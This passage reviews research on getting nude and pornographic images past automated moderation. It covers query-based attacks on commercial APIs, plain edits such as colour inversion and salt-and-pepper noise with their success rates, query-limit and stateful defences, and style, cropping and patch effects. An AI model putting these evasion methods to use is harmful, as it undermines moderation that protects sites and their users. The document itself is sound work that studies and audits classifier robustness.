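AWS flagged 84 of the images, but the researchers ran neither search on it because its free allowance of 5,000 queries a month was too small. They left Google out of the local search because its detector returns a likelihood word instead of a score. An image counted as a success only if the verdict changed completely, so a change from "porn" to "sexy" did not count.

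The boundary method succeeded more often on every service where Li and colleagues tried both, but it damaged the pictures more. Successful images from the local search all had a structural similarity above 0.9, and on Alibaba they differed from the originals by an average of 142 pixels out of 50,176. For the boundary method, the researchers counted a result only if the search had restored more than 80% of the pixels, and viewers could still see some of the remaining paint.

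The attacks succeeded most often against Azure, which also flagged the fewest unaltered images, missing 46 of 100. The boundary method got about 43 of the other 54 past the detector. If the 46 missed images still passed after the same treatment, only about 11 of the 100 would remain flagged. Baidu and Alibaba resisted both searches better. The researchers speculate that stricter censorship of pornography in China led those companies to work harder on detecting it.

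The sample is small, and the researchers chose the pictures by hand. They also shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack and saved it as a PNG, which preserves pixel values exactly. Those conditions favour an attack that depends on single pixels. A phone photograph has millions of pixels, and a service that shrinks it will blend each altered pixel with its neighbours. Li and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which many sites apply to uploads, hinders these attacks somewhat.

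### Coarser scores

Score-based searches rely on small differences between scores, which a service could try to hide by rounding. In the linear example, changing one pixel value by 0.01 moves the total by 0.0002. At a total of 5, that changes the probability by about 0.0000013, so a service that rounds to two decimal places would return the same number before and after the change.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested this defence on their own models for small images. Without rounding, their best attacks succeeded nearly every time. With probabilities rounded to two decimals, no attack they tried had a success rate above 28%. The attacks that did best against rounding used larger trial changes, which moved the score enough to change its rounded value. They did not repeat the test on Clarifai or design a new attack to deal with rounding, so 28% is not an upper limit.

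Results on real services are less encouraging for hiding scores as a defence. Li and colleagues note that AWS and Alibaba already returned rough scores, possibly as a defence, and that their boundary method succeeded on 78% of images at Google, which returned only words. They acknowledge that hiding scores entirely would hinder their searches, but say that decision-based attacks would still work with more queries. Sites also need scores to set their own thresholds and decide which images to send to human reviewers.

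### Query limits and repeated images

Li and colleagues conclude that a generous cap on queries would not help, and that a strict one would affect websites that legitimately check many uploads in a short time. A cap would stop an attack that needs a million queries, but the successful searches on pornography detectors were much shorter. The longest took 2,820 queries, on Baidu, and more than half took 1,000 or fewer. These counts exclude failed searches, so they understate how many queries an attacker would use on a whole collection.

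The total number of queries may also be the wrong thing to count. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a social network will tolerate many harmless uploads but may suspend an account after a few flagged ones. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

In tests of existing decision-based attacks, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. Redesigning several of the attacks to approach the decision boundary from the side the classifier allows reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some redesigned versions needed hundreds of times as many harmless queries, so an ordinary cap on total queries could stop them.

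Account suspensions matter only if the attacker searches through the site itself. Bhagoji and colleagues note that an attacker can instead pose as a customer of the company that supplies the site's classifier, find an image that passes, and upload it to the site. A moderation company expects its customers to send nude images, so a high share of flagged queries would not look suspicious. The site could still reject the image if it resizes images differently or uses another threshold.

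The supplier could detect the search by looking for a long series of nearly identical pictures. "Stateful" defences remember earlier queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed one, and *Blacklight* (2020) followed with what it describes as a scalable defence against query-based attacks. A later paper gives its conclusion in its title, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023).

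### Newer tests

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial nudity detector, which they did not name. It rates images from 1 to 5, and they treated a 4 or 5 as flagged. Their redesigned attack needed a median of 79 flagged queries per image, while the version it was based on needed 2.2 times as many.

This detector was harder to fool than their research models. The 79 queries brought the median perturbation down only to 32/255, which may well be visible, whereas 103 to 181 flagged queries had brought it down to 8/255 on the research models. The researchers suspect this is because the service accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixel values are whole numbers, so the search can't make very fine adjustments.

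To avoid collecting nude photographs, they used 200 ImageNet pictures that LAION's detector had confidently labelled NSFW. Some of these may have been false positives, which may be easier to get classified as safe than clearly pornographic images.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes a tool for backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger, instead of a query search, makes a model give the wrong answer. It reports that in an October 2026 test the tool worked on FalconsAI's NSFW classifier without access to the training data or weights. This result is little help in estimating how many queries a search would need on a current service. The detailed figures for named commercial detectors still date from 2018 and 2019, and the companies may have replaced those models since.

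## Audits of commercial services with noise, blur and colour changes

Alecci and colleagues measured how often a single ordinary edit, such as removing the colour or adding grain, is enough to make a commercial service misclassify a picture. This differs from a search, which tailors a picture to one service through repeated queries. Their audit, published in July 2026, sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch.

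### How the 2026 audit worked

The researchers used seven transformations, three of which have no strength setting. Greyscale keeps each pixel's brightness but drops its colour, colour inversion produces a photographic negative, and "split-merge RGB" separates the red, green and blue channels and recombines them. The other four can be weak or strong. Box blur replaces each pixel with the average of the square around it, and Gaussian blur does much the same but gives nearby pixels more weight. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel value, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

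Five of the seven edits come from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), an earlier paper by Alecci, Marchiori and three others about attacks that transfer between models. The edits generally did poorly in that paper against classifiers the researchers had trained on simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. But they beat gradient-based and similar computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly when the attacker's substitute model had a different architecture from the target. An attacker usually doesn't know a commercial service's architecture, so plain edits are reasonable to test.

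Alecci and colleagues first sent 1,000 unaltered pornographic images from the LSPD research collection to each of the three services. OpenAI flagged 912, Amazon 962 and Google 985. They calculated the attack success rate against each service using only the images it had flagged.

For each image, the researchers applied the strongest blur or noise that still met the minimum MS-SSIM described earlier. This is stricter than the rule in the 2023 paper, which required an average similarity of 0.4 on a related measure, so some images could fall far below that limit if others stayed well above it.

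For a given similarity limit, the audit tries each edit once per image, at the strongest level permitted. An image that the service flags at that level might pass at a weaker one, so someone who tried every permitted level would match or exceed the reported success rates.

### Results on pornographic images

The table shows the rates for colour inversion and for salt-and-pepper noise at a minimum MS-SSIM of 0.6. The number of images in brackets is each rate multiplied by the number of images the service initially flagged.

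| Service | Flagged before editing, out of 1,000 | Passed after colour inversion | Passed after salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 43.97% (423) | 45.53% (438) |
| Google | 985 | 6.29% (62) | 31.68% (312) |
| OpenAI | 912 | 8.11% (74) | 30.37% (277) |

If the 38 images that Amazon missed before editing also passed after inversion, Amazon would miss 461 of the 1,000 inverted images. On the same assumption, Google would miss 77 and OpenAI 162. Inversion's attack success rate is less than two percentage points higher against OpenAI than against Google, but OpenAI would miss about twice as many images because it had already missed 88 before editing.

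Removing the colour was much less effective. Across the services, 1.12% to 4.17% of flagged images passed in greyscale. OpenAI had the highest rate, at 38 of 912 images. Split-merge RGB got only 12 of the 912 past OpenAI.

These rates treat each edit separately, but an uploader could try several. At Amazon, 423 images passed after inversion and 438 after noise. An uploader who tried both edits could get between 438 and 861 of the 962 images through, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

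The rates also depend on how the researchers turned each service's reply into a decision. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label, so all 423 inverted images that passed had lost every label. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists top-level labels for alcohol, gambling and rude gestures as well as nudity. A nude photograph with a glass of wine would therefore still count as unsafe if it lost its nudity labels but kept the alcohol one. This rule probably makes Amazon look more robust than it would be on a site that blocks only explicit content.

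The attack success rates that Alecci and colleagues reported for Google could be too high or too low for a particular site, depending on the rating at which it acts. Robinson (2016), who worked for Google, wrote in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* that Google computes a score between 0 and 1 and converts it to a likelihood word. Robinson suggested that cautious customers review everything rated "possible" or higher, and that customers who want few false alarms remove only images rated "very likely". Alecci and colleagues counted an image as caught if it was rated "likely" or higher. An image that fell from "likely" to "possible" therefore counted as a successful attack, although a cautious site would still send it to a reviewer. A site that acted only on "very likely" would pass some altered images that the audit counted as caught.

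The researchers used OpenAI's overall flag. OpenAI's developer guide advises customers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions. A site that sets a lower threshold for sexual content might catch some of the images that passed in the audit, but would also raise more false alarms.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that building a moderation service on a large general model doesn't make it robust. Their results support this, since OpenAI's service, which is built on GPT-4o, performed about as well as Google's. The gaps of one or two percentage points could be due to chance, because each service was tested on fewer than 1,000 images. The audit can't isolate the general model's effect, because the companies also used different training data and thresholds. The accuracy results in OpenAI's information sheet for developers don't help, because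 they cover only text.

### Results on other kinds of image

OpenAI's service is free, so the researchers used it for a larger test with two more collections. These were the 3,010 UnsafeBench images in the part covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Hateful Memes, which has 11,605 pictures with captions written on them. OpenAI flagged 704 of the UnsafeBench images and 1,337 of the memes. Both collections also contain harmless images, so the unflagged ones were not necessarily misses.

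| Collection | Flagged before editing | Passed in greyscale | Passed after colour inversion | Passed after split-merge RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPD | 912 | 4.17% | 8.11% | 1.32% |
| UnsafeBench | 704 | 16.34% | 34.66% | 16.90% |
| Hateful Memes | 1,337 | 13.61% | 21.47% | 14.14% |

All three edits worked much better outside the pornographic collection. Greyscale succeeded about four times as often on UnsafeBench as on LSPD, and split-merge RGB nearly thirteen times as often. A site that tested OpenAI's service only on clear-cut pornography would therefore overestimate how well the service handles more varied uploads.

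When the researchers required edited images to stay very similar to the originals, blur and noise also worked well on the memes but had low success rates on the LSPD images. As the researchers relaxed this requirement, success rates rose more sharply for LSPD than for the other collections.

The results for memes are hard to interpret. Alecci and colleagues present them as evidence about content whose meaning comes from text and image together. However, according to OpenAI's guide, the hate and harassment categories work only on text, and an image sent without text scores 0 in both. If the researchers sent the memes as images alone, OpenAI can only have flagged the 1,337 for sexual, violent or self-harm content. The success rates would then measure how often memes lost one of those flags, not how well the service recognises hate.

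For each category of content in UnsafeBench, the researchers averaged the success rates of all the edits. Self-harm images were the easiest to get past OpenAI, followed by sexual images. Violent images were the hardest at most similarity limits. The result for sexual images is the one relevant to nudity, and a single rate for all "unsafe" content would hide it.

OpenAI's performance on unedited images can vary in the same way. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared the output of several moderation systems with eight people's ratings of 1,500 AI-generated images. The table gives the share of harmful images that the two commercial services caught in each category.

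| Content | OpenAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 30.4% | 70.7% |
| Violence and gore | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 64.9% |

OpenAI's service caught 30.4% of the sexually explicit images in this test, compared with 91.2% of the pornographic images in LSPD. Part of the gap comes from differences between the images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted images as explicit even if raters found them only mildly so, and they suggest that moderation systems may struggle with synthetic images because their developers trained them mainly on real ones. The missed images got past the service unedited, so the attack success rate would measure only a small part of the problem for uploads like these.

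OpenAI's misses had a lot to do with the cut-off of 0.5 that Giakoumoglou and colleagues used. Many harmful images scored below it, although the model could usually tell them apart from other images. A randomly chosen explicit image scored higher than a randomly chosen non-explicit one 92% of the time, and the equivalent figure for self-harm was 95%. Amazon caught more explicit images but made more false alarms. The raters had judged only 64.7% of the images it flagged to be explicit, against 98.2% for OpenAI.

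Amazon was clearly better than OpenAI at finding explicit AI-generated images but much worse at recognising pornographic photographs in negative. Neither test gives a general ranking of the services.

### Results without a similarity limit

In another part of the audit, Alecci and colleagues looked for the weakest tested level of each edit that changed OpenAI's decision. They set no minimum similarity. Of the 912 LSPD images that OpenAI had flagged, all passed at some level of Gaussian noise, and all but four at some level of salt-and-pepper noise. Blur was less reliable, as no tested level of Gaussian blur changed the decision on 99 images, and no tested level of box blur changed it on 128.

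These high success rates are weak evidence of evasion, because enough noise turns any photograph into static, which a classifier is right to pass. A rate of 100% shows that the researchers tested noise strong enough to change every decision, but not whether a person could still see the nudity when the decision changed.

The researchers also reported how strong each edit had to be to change an image's label. For both kinds of noise, the median was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the strongest level they tested. They describe many of the images as changing label at low or moderate strength, but the scale depends on the maximum they chose. Doubling that maximum would have reduced the median to about 0.2 for the same pictures and the same amount of noise. The scales for blur and noise also have different units, so equal values need not mean equal damage. The MS-SSIM of each picture at the point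 where its label changed would be more informative.

In an early test of a commercial service, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) also raised the noise until the attack worked, but reported it in a more meaningful unit, the percentage of the image's values affected. They added salt-and-pepper noise to 100 ordinary photographs in steps of five percentage points until Google returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% noise on average, and by 35% the labels had changed for every picture. In 40 photographs of faces, the noise had to reach an average of 23.8% before Google stopped detecting the face.

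Hosseini and colleagues suggested that someone could use noise to get inappropriate images past a filter, but they tested object labels, faces and written text, not Google's nudity detector. A general labelling service has thousands of possible labels and can switch between them with little loss of confidence, so the amount of noise needed to change its answer is a poor guide to the amount needed to fool a nudity filter.

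### The plain edits of 2019

Alongside their search attacks, Li and colleagues tried five plain edits on pornographic images. They used the same five services and the same 100 pictures, and again counted only the pictures that each service had flagged at first. Their summary gives a success rate of 100% for these edits on every service. The results for individual edits are much less uniform:

| Edit | AWS | Azure | Google | Baidu | Alibaba |
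|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 11% | 22% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 46% | 56% | 54% | 2% | 3% |
| Black and white pixels only | 98% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Brightness, raised until the attack worked | 100% | 100% | 99% | 55% | 96% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, raised until the attack worked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The summary figure matches the best result for each service, and only salt-and-pepper noise reached 100% on all five. Li and colleagues kept increasing the noise until the detector failed. In their examples, the noise covers up to half the image, and at that level much of the original detail is lost. As in the 2026 test without a similarity limit, a rate of 100% mostly reflects how far the testers were willing to alter the image.

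Li and colleagues increased the brightness in the same way, by adding a constant to every pixel value and capping the result at 255, the maximum. In their strongest example the constant is 204, so every value above 51 becomes 255 and most of an ordinary photograph turns white. They acknowledge that brightening needed strong settings to reach a high success rate and that these settings greatly reduced image quality. Even then, only 55% of the images passed Baidu's detector.

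The edit that left only black and white pixels has no strength setting, but it also does a lot of damage. Unlike greyscale, it makes every pixel either black or white, and it arranges them to imitate shades of grey, much as a newspaper photograph does. Li and colleagues found that this made the content of pornographic images significantly harder to see, while politicians' faces remained easy to recognise. An edit can therefore be a serious problem for one type of detector and a minor one for another, even if it fools both at similar rates.

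Greyscale gives the clearest evidence about recognisable nudity, because it removes the colour and leaves the shapes and shading intact. It got about 12 of 54 flagged images past Azure, 9 of 84 past AWS and 4 of 90 past Google. It got none of the 95 images flagged by Baidu or the 67 flagged by Alibaba past those services. Across all five services, it succeeded in about 25 of 390 attempts, or 6%.

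The services differed more under Gaussian noise. At the same noise level, about half the images passed at AWS, Azure and Google, but only two each passed at Baidu and Alibaba.

Li and colleagues applied the same edits to violent images, often with more success. Greyscale got 84% of these images past Baidu, 31% past Google and 19% past Alibaba. The Baidu result comes from only 32 images, but the difference from its 0% for pornography is too large to be chance. For OpenAI in 2026, edits worked least well on violent images. The types of content that are easiest to disguise seem to vary by service.

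*Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) tested noise, rotation and colour changes on general image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Goodman and Wei tried four fixed versions of each edit instead of increasing its strength until the attack worked. They report success rates of about 100% on every service except Amazon, where the rate was about 50%.

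Goodman and Wei tested the services on 100 photographs of cats and counted an attack as successful whenever the top label was no longer "cat". This is much easier than changing a nudity filter's decision, since any other label counts as a success. Microsoft's service correctly labelled only 58 of the unaltered photographs. Goodman and Wei speculated that Amazon did better because it cleaned up images before classifying them. Seven years later, Amazon had the worst result of the three services in the audit on both inverted and noisy pornography, which shows that a test on cats is a poor guide to a nudity filter's robustness.

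### Comparing 2019 with 2026

Salt-and-pepper noise had a success rate of 100% in 2019 and between 30% and 46% in 2026. These rates don't show whether commercial filters improved, because the two studies measured success differently. Li and colleagues raised the noise until each attack worked, while the 2026 rates come from one noisy version of each image at a minimum similarity of 0.6. When Alecci and colleagues removed the similarity limit, salt-and-pepper noise eventually got 99.56% of the images past OpenAI, close to the 2019 result.

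Greyscale allows the fairest comparison between the two studies because it has no strength setting. Only Amazon and Google appear in both. Google passed 4% of greyscale images in 2019 and between 1.12% and 4.17% in 2026. The earlier test used only 90 images, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Amazon's rate fell from 11% in 2019 to at most 4.17% in 2026. The 2019 figure comes from nine successes among 84 images, so the true rate that year could have been anywhere from about 6% to 19%. That whole range is above the 2026 figure, which suggests that something changed.

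Amazon has updated its model at least twice since the first study appeared. AWS (2019) announced in August of that year that its detection of explicit and suggestive content missed 36% fewer images on average and raised 68% fewer false alarms. In 2024 it moved customers from version 6.1 of the moderation model to version 7, which added new categories and which AWS describes as more accurate overall. Neither announcement includes results on altered images. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs may extend to greyscale ones, but Amazon's high failure rate on photographic negatives shows that it doesn't extend to every edit.

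The improvement could also come from differences between the tests. Li and colleagues used hand-picked, shrunken pictures, while the later audit used an existing research collection. Amazon's new categories may have contributed too. Because any label counts as unsafe, each new category gives an altered image another way to stay flagged, even if Amazon no longer recognises the nudity.

Results for the other services cannot be compared over time. OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024, and the 2026 audit left out Azure, Baidu and Alibaba. To measure a trend, researchers would have to send the same images with the same edits to the same service at intervals, apply the same rule to its replies, and record the model version each time. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may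 have to recalibrate them.

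## Experiments with cropping, overlays and artistic style

Noise, blur and colour changes do not alter a photograph's composition. An uploader can also crop a picture, cover part of it, redraw it in another style, or exploit a difference between the file the classifier reads and the picture people see. Researchers have tested these other methods less thoroughly on nudity classifiers, and several of the best-known experiments used only general image classifiers.

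### Oil paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues first grouped the sexual images that Stable Diffusion's filter, LAION's detector and the older NudeNet classifier had misclassified, using the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Two kinds of AI-generated image stood out among those wrongly classified as safe: nudity in an artistic style, and grids of smaller images, usually four or nine. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in real photographs.

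To test whether style and layout caused the misses, the researchers altered 20 sexual photographs that NudeNet and LAION's detector had correctly flagged, and 20 violent ones that Q16 had correctly flagged. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths while keeping its shapes, and rebuilt it as grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 smaller images. This gave nine variations of each photograph, 360 in total.

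The researchers then checked by hand that the painted versions still showed the same content. A painting that no longer shows nudity doesn't count as a successful attack. Only 17 originals and 153 painted versions remained. Since 153 is nine times 17, the researchers probably dropped a photograph entirely if any of its painted versions had changed too much. If so, 23 of the 40 photographs failed the check, which suggests that repainting often alters what a picture shows.

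On the remaining images, accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids became finer. However, the sample is tiny and includes violent images. At most 16 photographs can have contributed to the results on nudity, so each one changes the accuracy by at least six percentage points. The classifiers had also labelled every original correctly, so their accuracy could not rise, which makes the downward trend more informative than the fact that accuracy dropped.

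The experiment did not include a version that Stable Diffusion redrew as an ordinary photograph, so it is hard to separate the effect of the oil-painting style from that of other changes the generator made.

The grids' effect may come more from the small size of each picture than from the layout. When a 4×4 grid is resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of *open_nsfw*, each picture is only 56 by 56 pixels. A person can enlarge the original file to see the details, but the classifier receives only the resized version.

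### Real and AI-generated images

Qu and colleagues also compared how well the classifiers judged real and AI-generated images that nobody had altered. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores for sexual content.

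| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (older classifier) | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NudeNet had the lowest score on both kinds of image, but its drop of 0.054 was about half that of LAION's detector or Stable Diffusion's filter. MultiHeaded improved by 0.123, probably because its developers trained it only on AI-generated images, while NudeNet and LAION's detector were trained on real ones. Training data can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA improved even more than MultiHeaded without special training on generated nudity.

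F1 scores can also differ between two collections because one has a larger share of unsafe images. A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones scores 0.80 if half the images are unsafe, but 0.62 if only a fifth are. Across all 11 categories in the study, 36% of the real images and 44% of the AI-generated ones were unsafe. If the sexual images followed the same pattern, this difference would have slightly raised NudeNet's score on the AI-generated set, so it would not explain the drop.

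F1 scores on the same benchmark can vary considerably between tests. *KidsNanny* (2026) ran several newer classifiers on 1,054 images from the benchmark's sexual category. Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 76.68%, compared with the 64.2% its developers had reported. This difference is more than twice the size of NudeNet's drop, and *KidsNanny* suggests that the threshold, the prompt or the choice of test images may account for it. Qu and colleagues treated real and AI-generated images in the same way, so the threshold and prompt cannot explain their results, but the choice of images could.

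Nearly all the AI-generated images came from Stable Diffusion, so the scores may not apply to images from newer generators. Three of the researchers labelled the images, and their agreement was only moderate (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

### Cartoons and sketches

Hand-drawn nudity did not consistently get past classifiers in *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024), even though Yahoo had excluded sketches and cartoons from the scope of *open_nsfw*. The study tested seven models on 400 photographs of nude people, 400 pornographic cartoons and 500 pornographic sketches, along with harmless pictures of each type. The table gives the share of nude or pornographic images that each model missed.

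| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 33% | 7% | 32.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 16.75% | 2.75% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 6.75% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.25% | 1.25% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 4.25% | 1.25% | 19.2% |

All seven models missed a smaller share of cartoons than of photographs. They all did worse on sketches than on cartoons, perhaps because sketches have less colour and shading, but only the two Llama models did clearly worse on sketches than on photographs. Azure's moderation service was also less accurate on sketches than on photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues quote its accuracy as 97% on cartoons, 87% on photographs and 81% on sketches, compared with 97%, 84% and 93% for Amazon's service.

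The photographs and drawings differed in content as well as style. The photographs showed nude people in places such as forests, supermarkets and streets, often with the body taking up little of the frame, whereas the drawings were pornographic. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the two dedicated moderation models may recognise explicit content better than plain nudity. The audit by Alecci and colleagues supports this, since OpenAI's service missed only 8.8% of its pornographic photographs.

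None of the drawings reproduced any of the photographs, so the comparison can't be used to calculate an attack success rate for changing an image's style. It does show that drawings don't always get past a moderation model.

OpenAI's service raised no false alarms in any of the three collections, so a site could probably lower its threshold and catch more of the nude images without wrongly flagging many others. The models in this test date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones.

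### Artworks that classifiers flag

Style can also lead to the opposite error, where a classifier flags art that a site would want to allow. Besides the WikiArt nudes, Riccio and colleagues tested their three classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms and other online services had censored, and on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against online art censorship, supplied the censored works, which were by nearly 80 artists. The table shows the share of each collection that the classifiers flagged.

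| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port of *open_nsfw* | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| Bumble's model | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Bumble's model flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive towards nudity in general rather than better at recognising art.

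All three classifiers flagged the censored works more often than the WikiArt nudes. One possible reason is that 67% of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. Another is that platforms may have used automatic filters to find these works, in which case the collection would consist largely of art that such filters tend to flag.

Among the WikiArt nudes, all three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, who painted fairly realistic nudes, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are elongated and simplified. This fits the idea that a less realistic style makes nudity harder to detect, though the two artists' works may also differ in pose and explicitness. NudeNet and Bumble's model were also more likely to flag female nudes than male ones.

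Riccio and colleagues then tried to get the classifiers to distinguish art from pornography by training each one further on WikiArt nudes labelled "safe" and pornography labelled "unsafe". All three were more than 95% accurate on new images from the same two sources. However, each classified only about 60% of the censored art as safe, which for Bumble's model was a drop of about 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the pixels alone may not contain enough information to separate contemporary art from pornography.

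They had more success with CLIP, which they used to compare each image with five phrases describing artistic nudity and five describing pornography. This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, compared with 95.8% for NudeNet. None of the pornographic images it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting. A classifier that allows artistic nudity may therefore also pass pornography that resembles art.

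### Is a painted nude unsafe?

Riccio and colleagues assume that platforms should allow artistic nudity, so they count every flagged artwork as a false alarm. Qu and colleagues instead judge an image by its content and intention, whatever its style, so they count an explicit oil painting as a miss if the classifier marks it as safe. They acknowledge that whether unsafe content remains unsafe when presented as art is an open question.

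Whether the WikiArt nudes count as acceptable can reverse the classifiers' ranking by error rate, even though their decisions stay the same. If all the nudes are acceptable, Bumble's model has the lowest error rate of the three classifiers, at 7.4%, and the port of *open_nsfw* has the highest, at 35.8%. If a site bans all nudity, Bumble's model has the highest, at 92.6%, and the *open_nsfw* port has the lowest, at 64.2%.

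Written policies also differ on artistic nudity. The nudity rule in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) expressly covers artistic, photographic and editorial nudity with no sexual intent. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can adapt to different policies, exempts artistic context under some policies but not others. Its policies include one for family-safe services and one for the digital archive of a gallery or museum.

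The social network Bluesky uses separate labels for different kinds of content. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that its "nudity" label covers everything from fine-art photographs and life drawing to casual selfies by adults. Another label, "sexual-figurative", mostly applies to anime, furry and digitally rendered characters with exaggerated sexual features. Repainting a photograph might change which label it should have on such a service, even if the nudity is still obvious.

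*PolicyShiftGuard* defines artistic context as a recognised work of art, such as an oil painting, a sculpture or high-art photography. A private photograph put through an oil-painting filter would not qualify. But some classifiers receive only pixels, not information about where a picture came from, so a site that uses one and exempts paintings may also exempt imitations.

### Cropping and surroundings

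Cropping can make nudity harder or easier for a classifier to detect. A classifier learns from whole pictures, so it may rely on a face, the outline of a body or a bed in the background as well as on exposed skin. A tight crop removes these clues and may leave an area of skin that is hard to identify, even for a person. But cropping out the surroundings also makes the body larger in the picture. A nude figure that takes up 5% of a photograph covers about 2,500 pixels after resizing to 224 by 224, and about 25,000 if a crop makes it fill half the frame.

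Two studies of nudity classifiers suggest that removing the surroundings can make a picture more likely to be flagged. Riccio and colleagues compared the five censored artworks that all three of their classifiers flagged with the 55 that all three passed. The two groups were similarly explicit, but the flagged works tended to show the body near the centre, with fewer objects and artistic elements around it.

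Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, built a detector that isolates each person in a picture and classifies the cropped image. In a test of 500 images, its 21 false alarms included three photographs of hands and feet. The researchers explain that these photographs were entirely skin-coloured and contained little else to help the model.

Both observations concern pictures that the classifiers happened to flag, and neither study compared different crops of the same picture. Li and colleagues and Alecci and colleagues also left cropping out of the edits they tried on commercial services. The evidence that cropping can fool a classifier comes from general image recognition. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites earlier findings that unusual crops, rotations and shifts can each change a model's label for an everyday object. Those findings are about object labels, so they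 don't show how often a cropped nude would get past a nudity classifier.

Surroundings also affect how classifiers label uncropped images. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) created 36,000 synthetic NSFW images with varied harmless elements and tested classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on them. Individual classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images. These figures are miss rates on new images, not attack success rates.

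The range shows that recent general models can still miss a substantial share of nudity when the scene varies. A site that tests its filter only on pictures dominated by a single body could easily underestimate how much nudity the filter will miss.

### Stickers and patches

If an opaque sticker covers an exposed breast, a body-part detector may find nothing to label, or it may label the breast as covered. This is a successful attack only if the picture still breaks the site's rules. A sticker that fully covers the only exposed part may make the photograph acceptable, in which case the detector is right to pass it.

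Spammers put stickers on pornographic adverts because, as Yuan and colleagues explain, covering a sensitive area can hide the features a classifier relies on while viewers still understand the sexual content. Their controlled experiment, which altered 250 pornographic images one edit at a time, did not include stickers, so they have no success rate for stickers alone.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' boundary method, which got images past commercial detectors with up to a fifth of their pixels still painted over. The method used hundreds of queries to choose which pixels to leave covered, so a sticker placed by eye and covering the same area would probably do worse.

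An adversarial patch adds misleading evidence to an image instead of hiding the real evidence. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printed sticker whose pattern is computed to outweigh the rest of the scene in a neural network's classification. When the researchers placed one on a table, a classifier identified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The same patch works in many scenes and positions, so an attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each picture.

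A small patch can have such a large effect because many networks average features from across the image, so one extreme value can outweigh many moderate ones. A standard ResNet-50, for example, divides a 224-by-224 image into a 7-by-7 grid of features and averages them before making its decision. If 48 of the 49 positions each contribute 1 point towards "unsafe" and a patch makes the last one contribute −100, the total is −52 and the decision changes, although 98% of the grid still indicates nudity. Real features overlap more than in this example.

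*Adversarial Patch* tested classifiers of everyday objects. A nudity filter has no "toaster" class to switch to, so a patch would have to make the whole picture look harmless. A patch might also have less effect on a body-part detector, which judges each region separately, unless it sits on or near the exposed part. *Adversarial camera stickers* placed the overlay on the camera lens instead of in the scene, using a translucent sticker with a pattern of dots. The sticker changed the labels that a ResNet-50 gave to objects in video, but this test did not involve nudity either.

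### Written words

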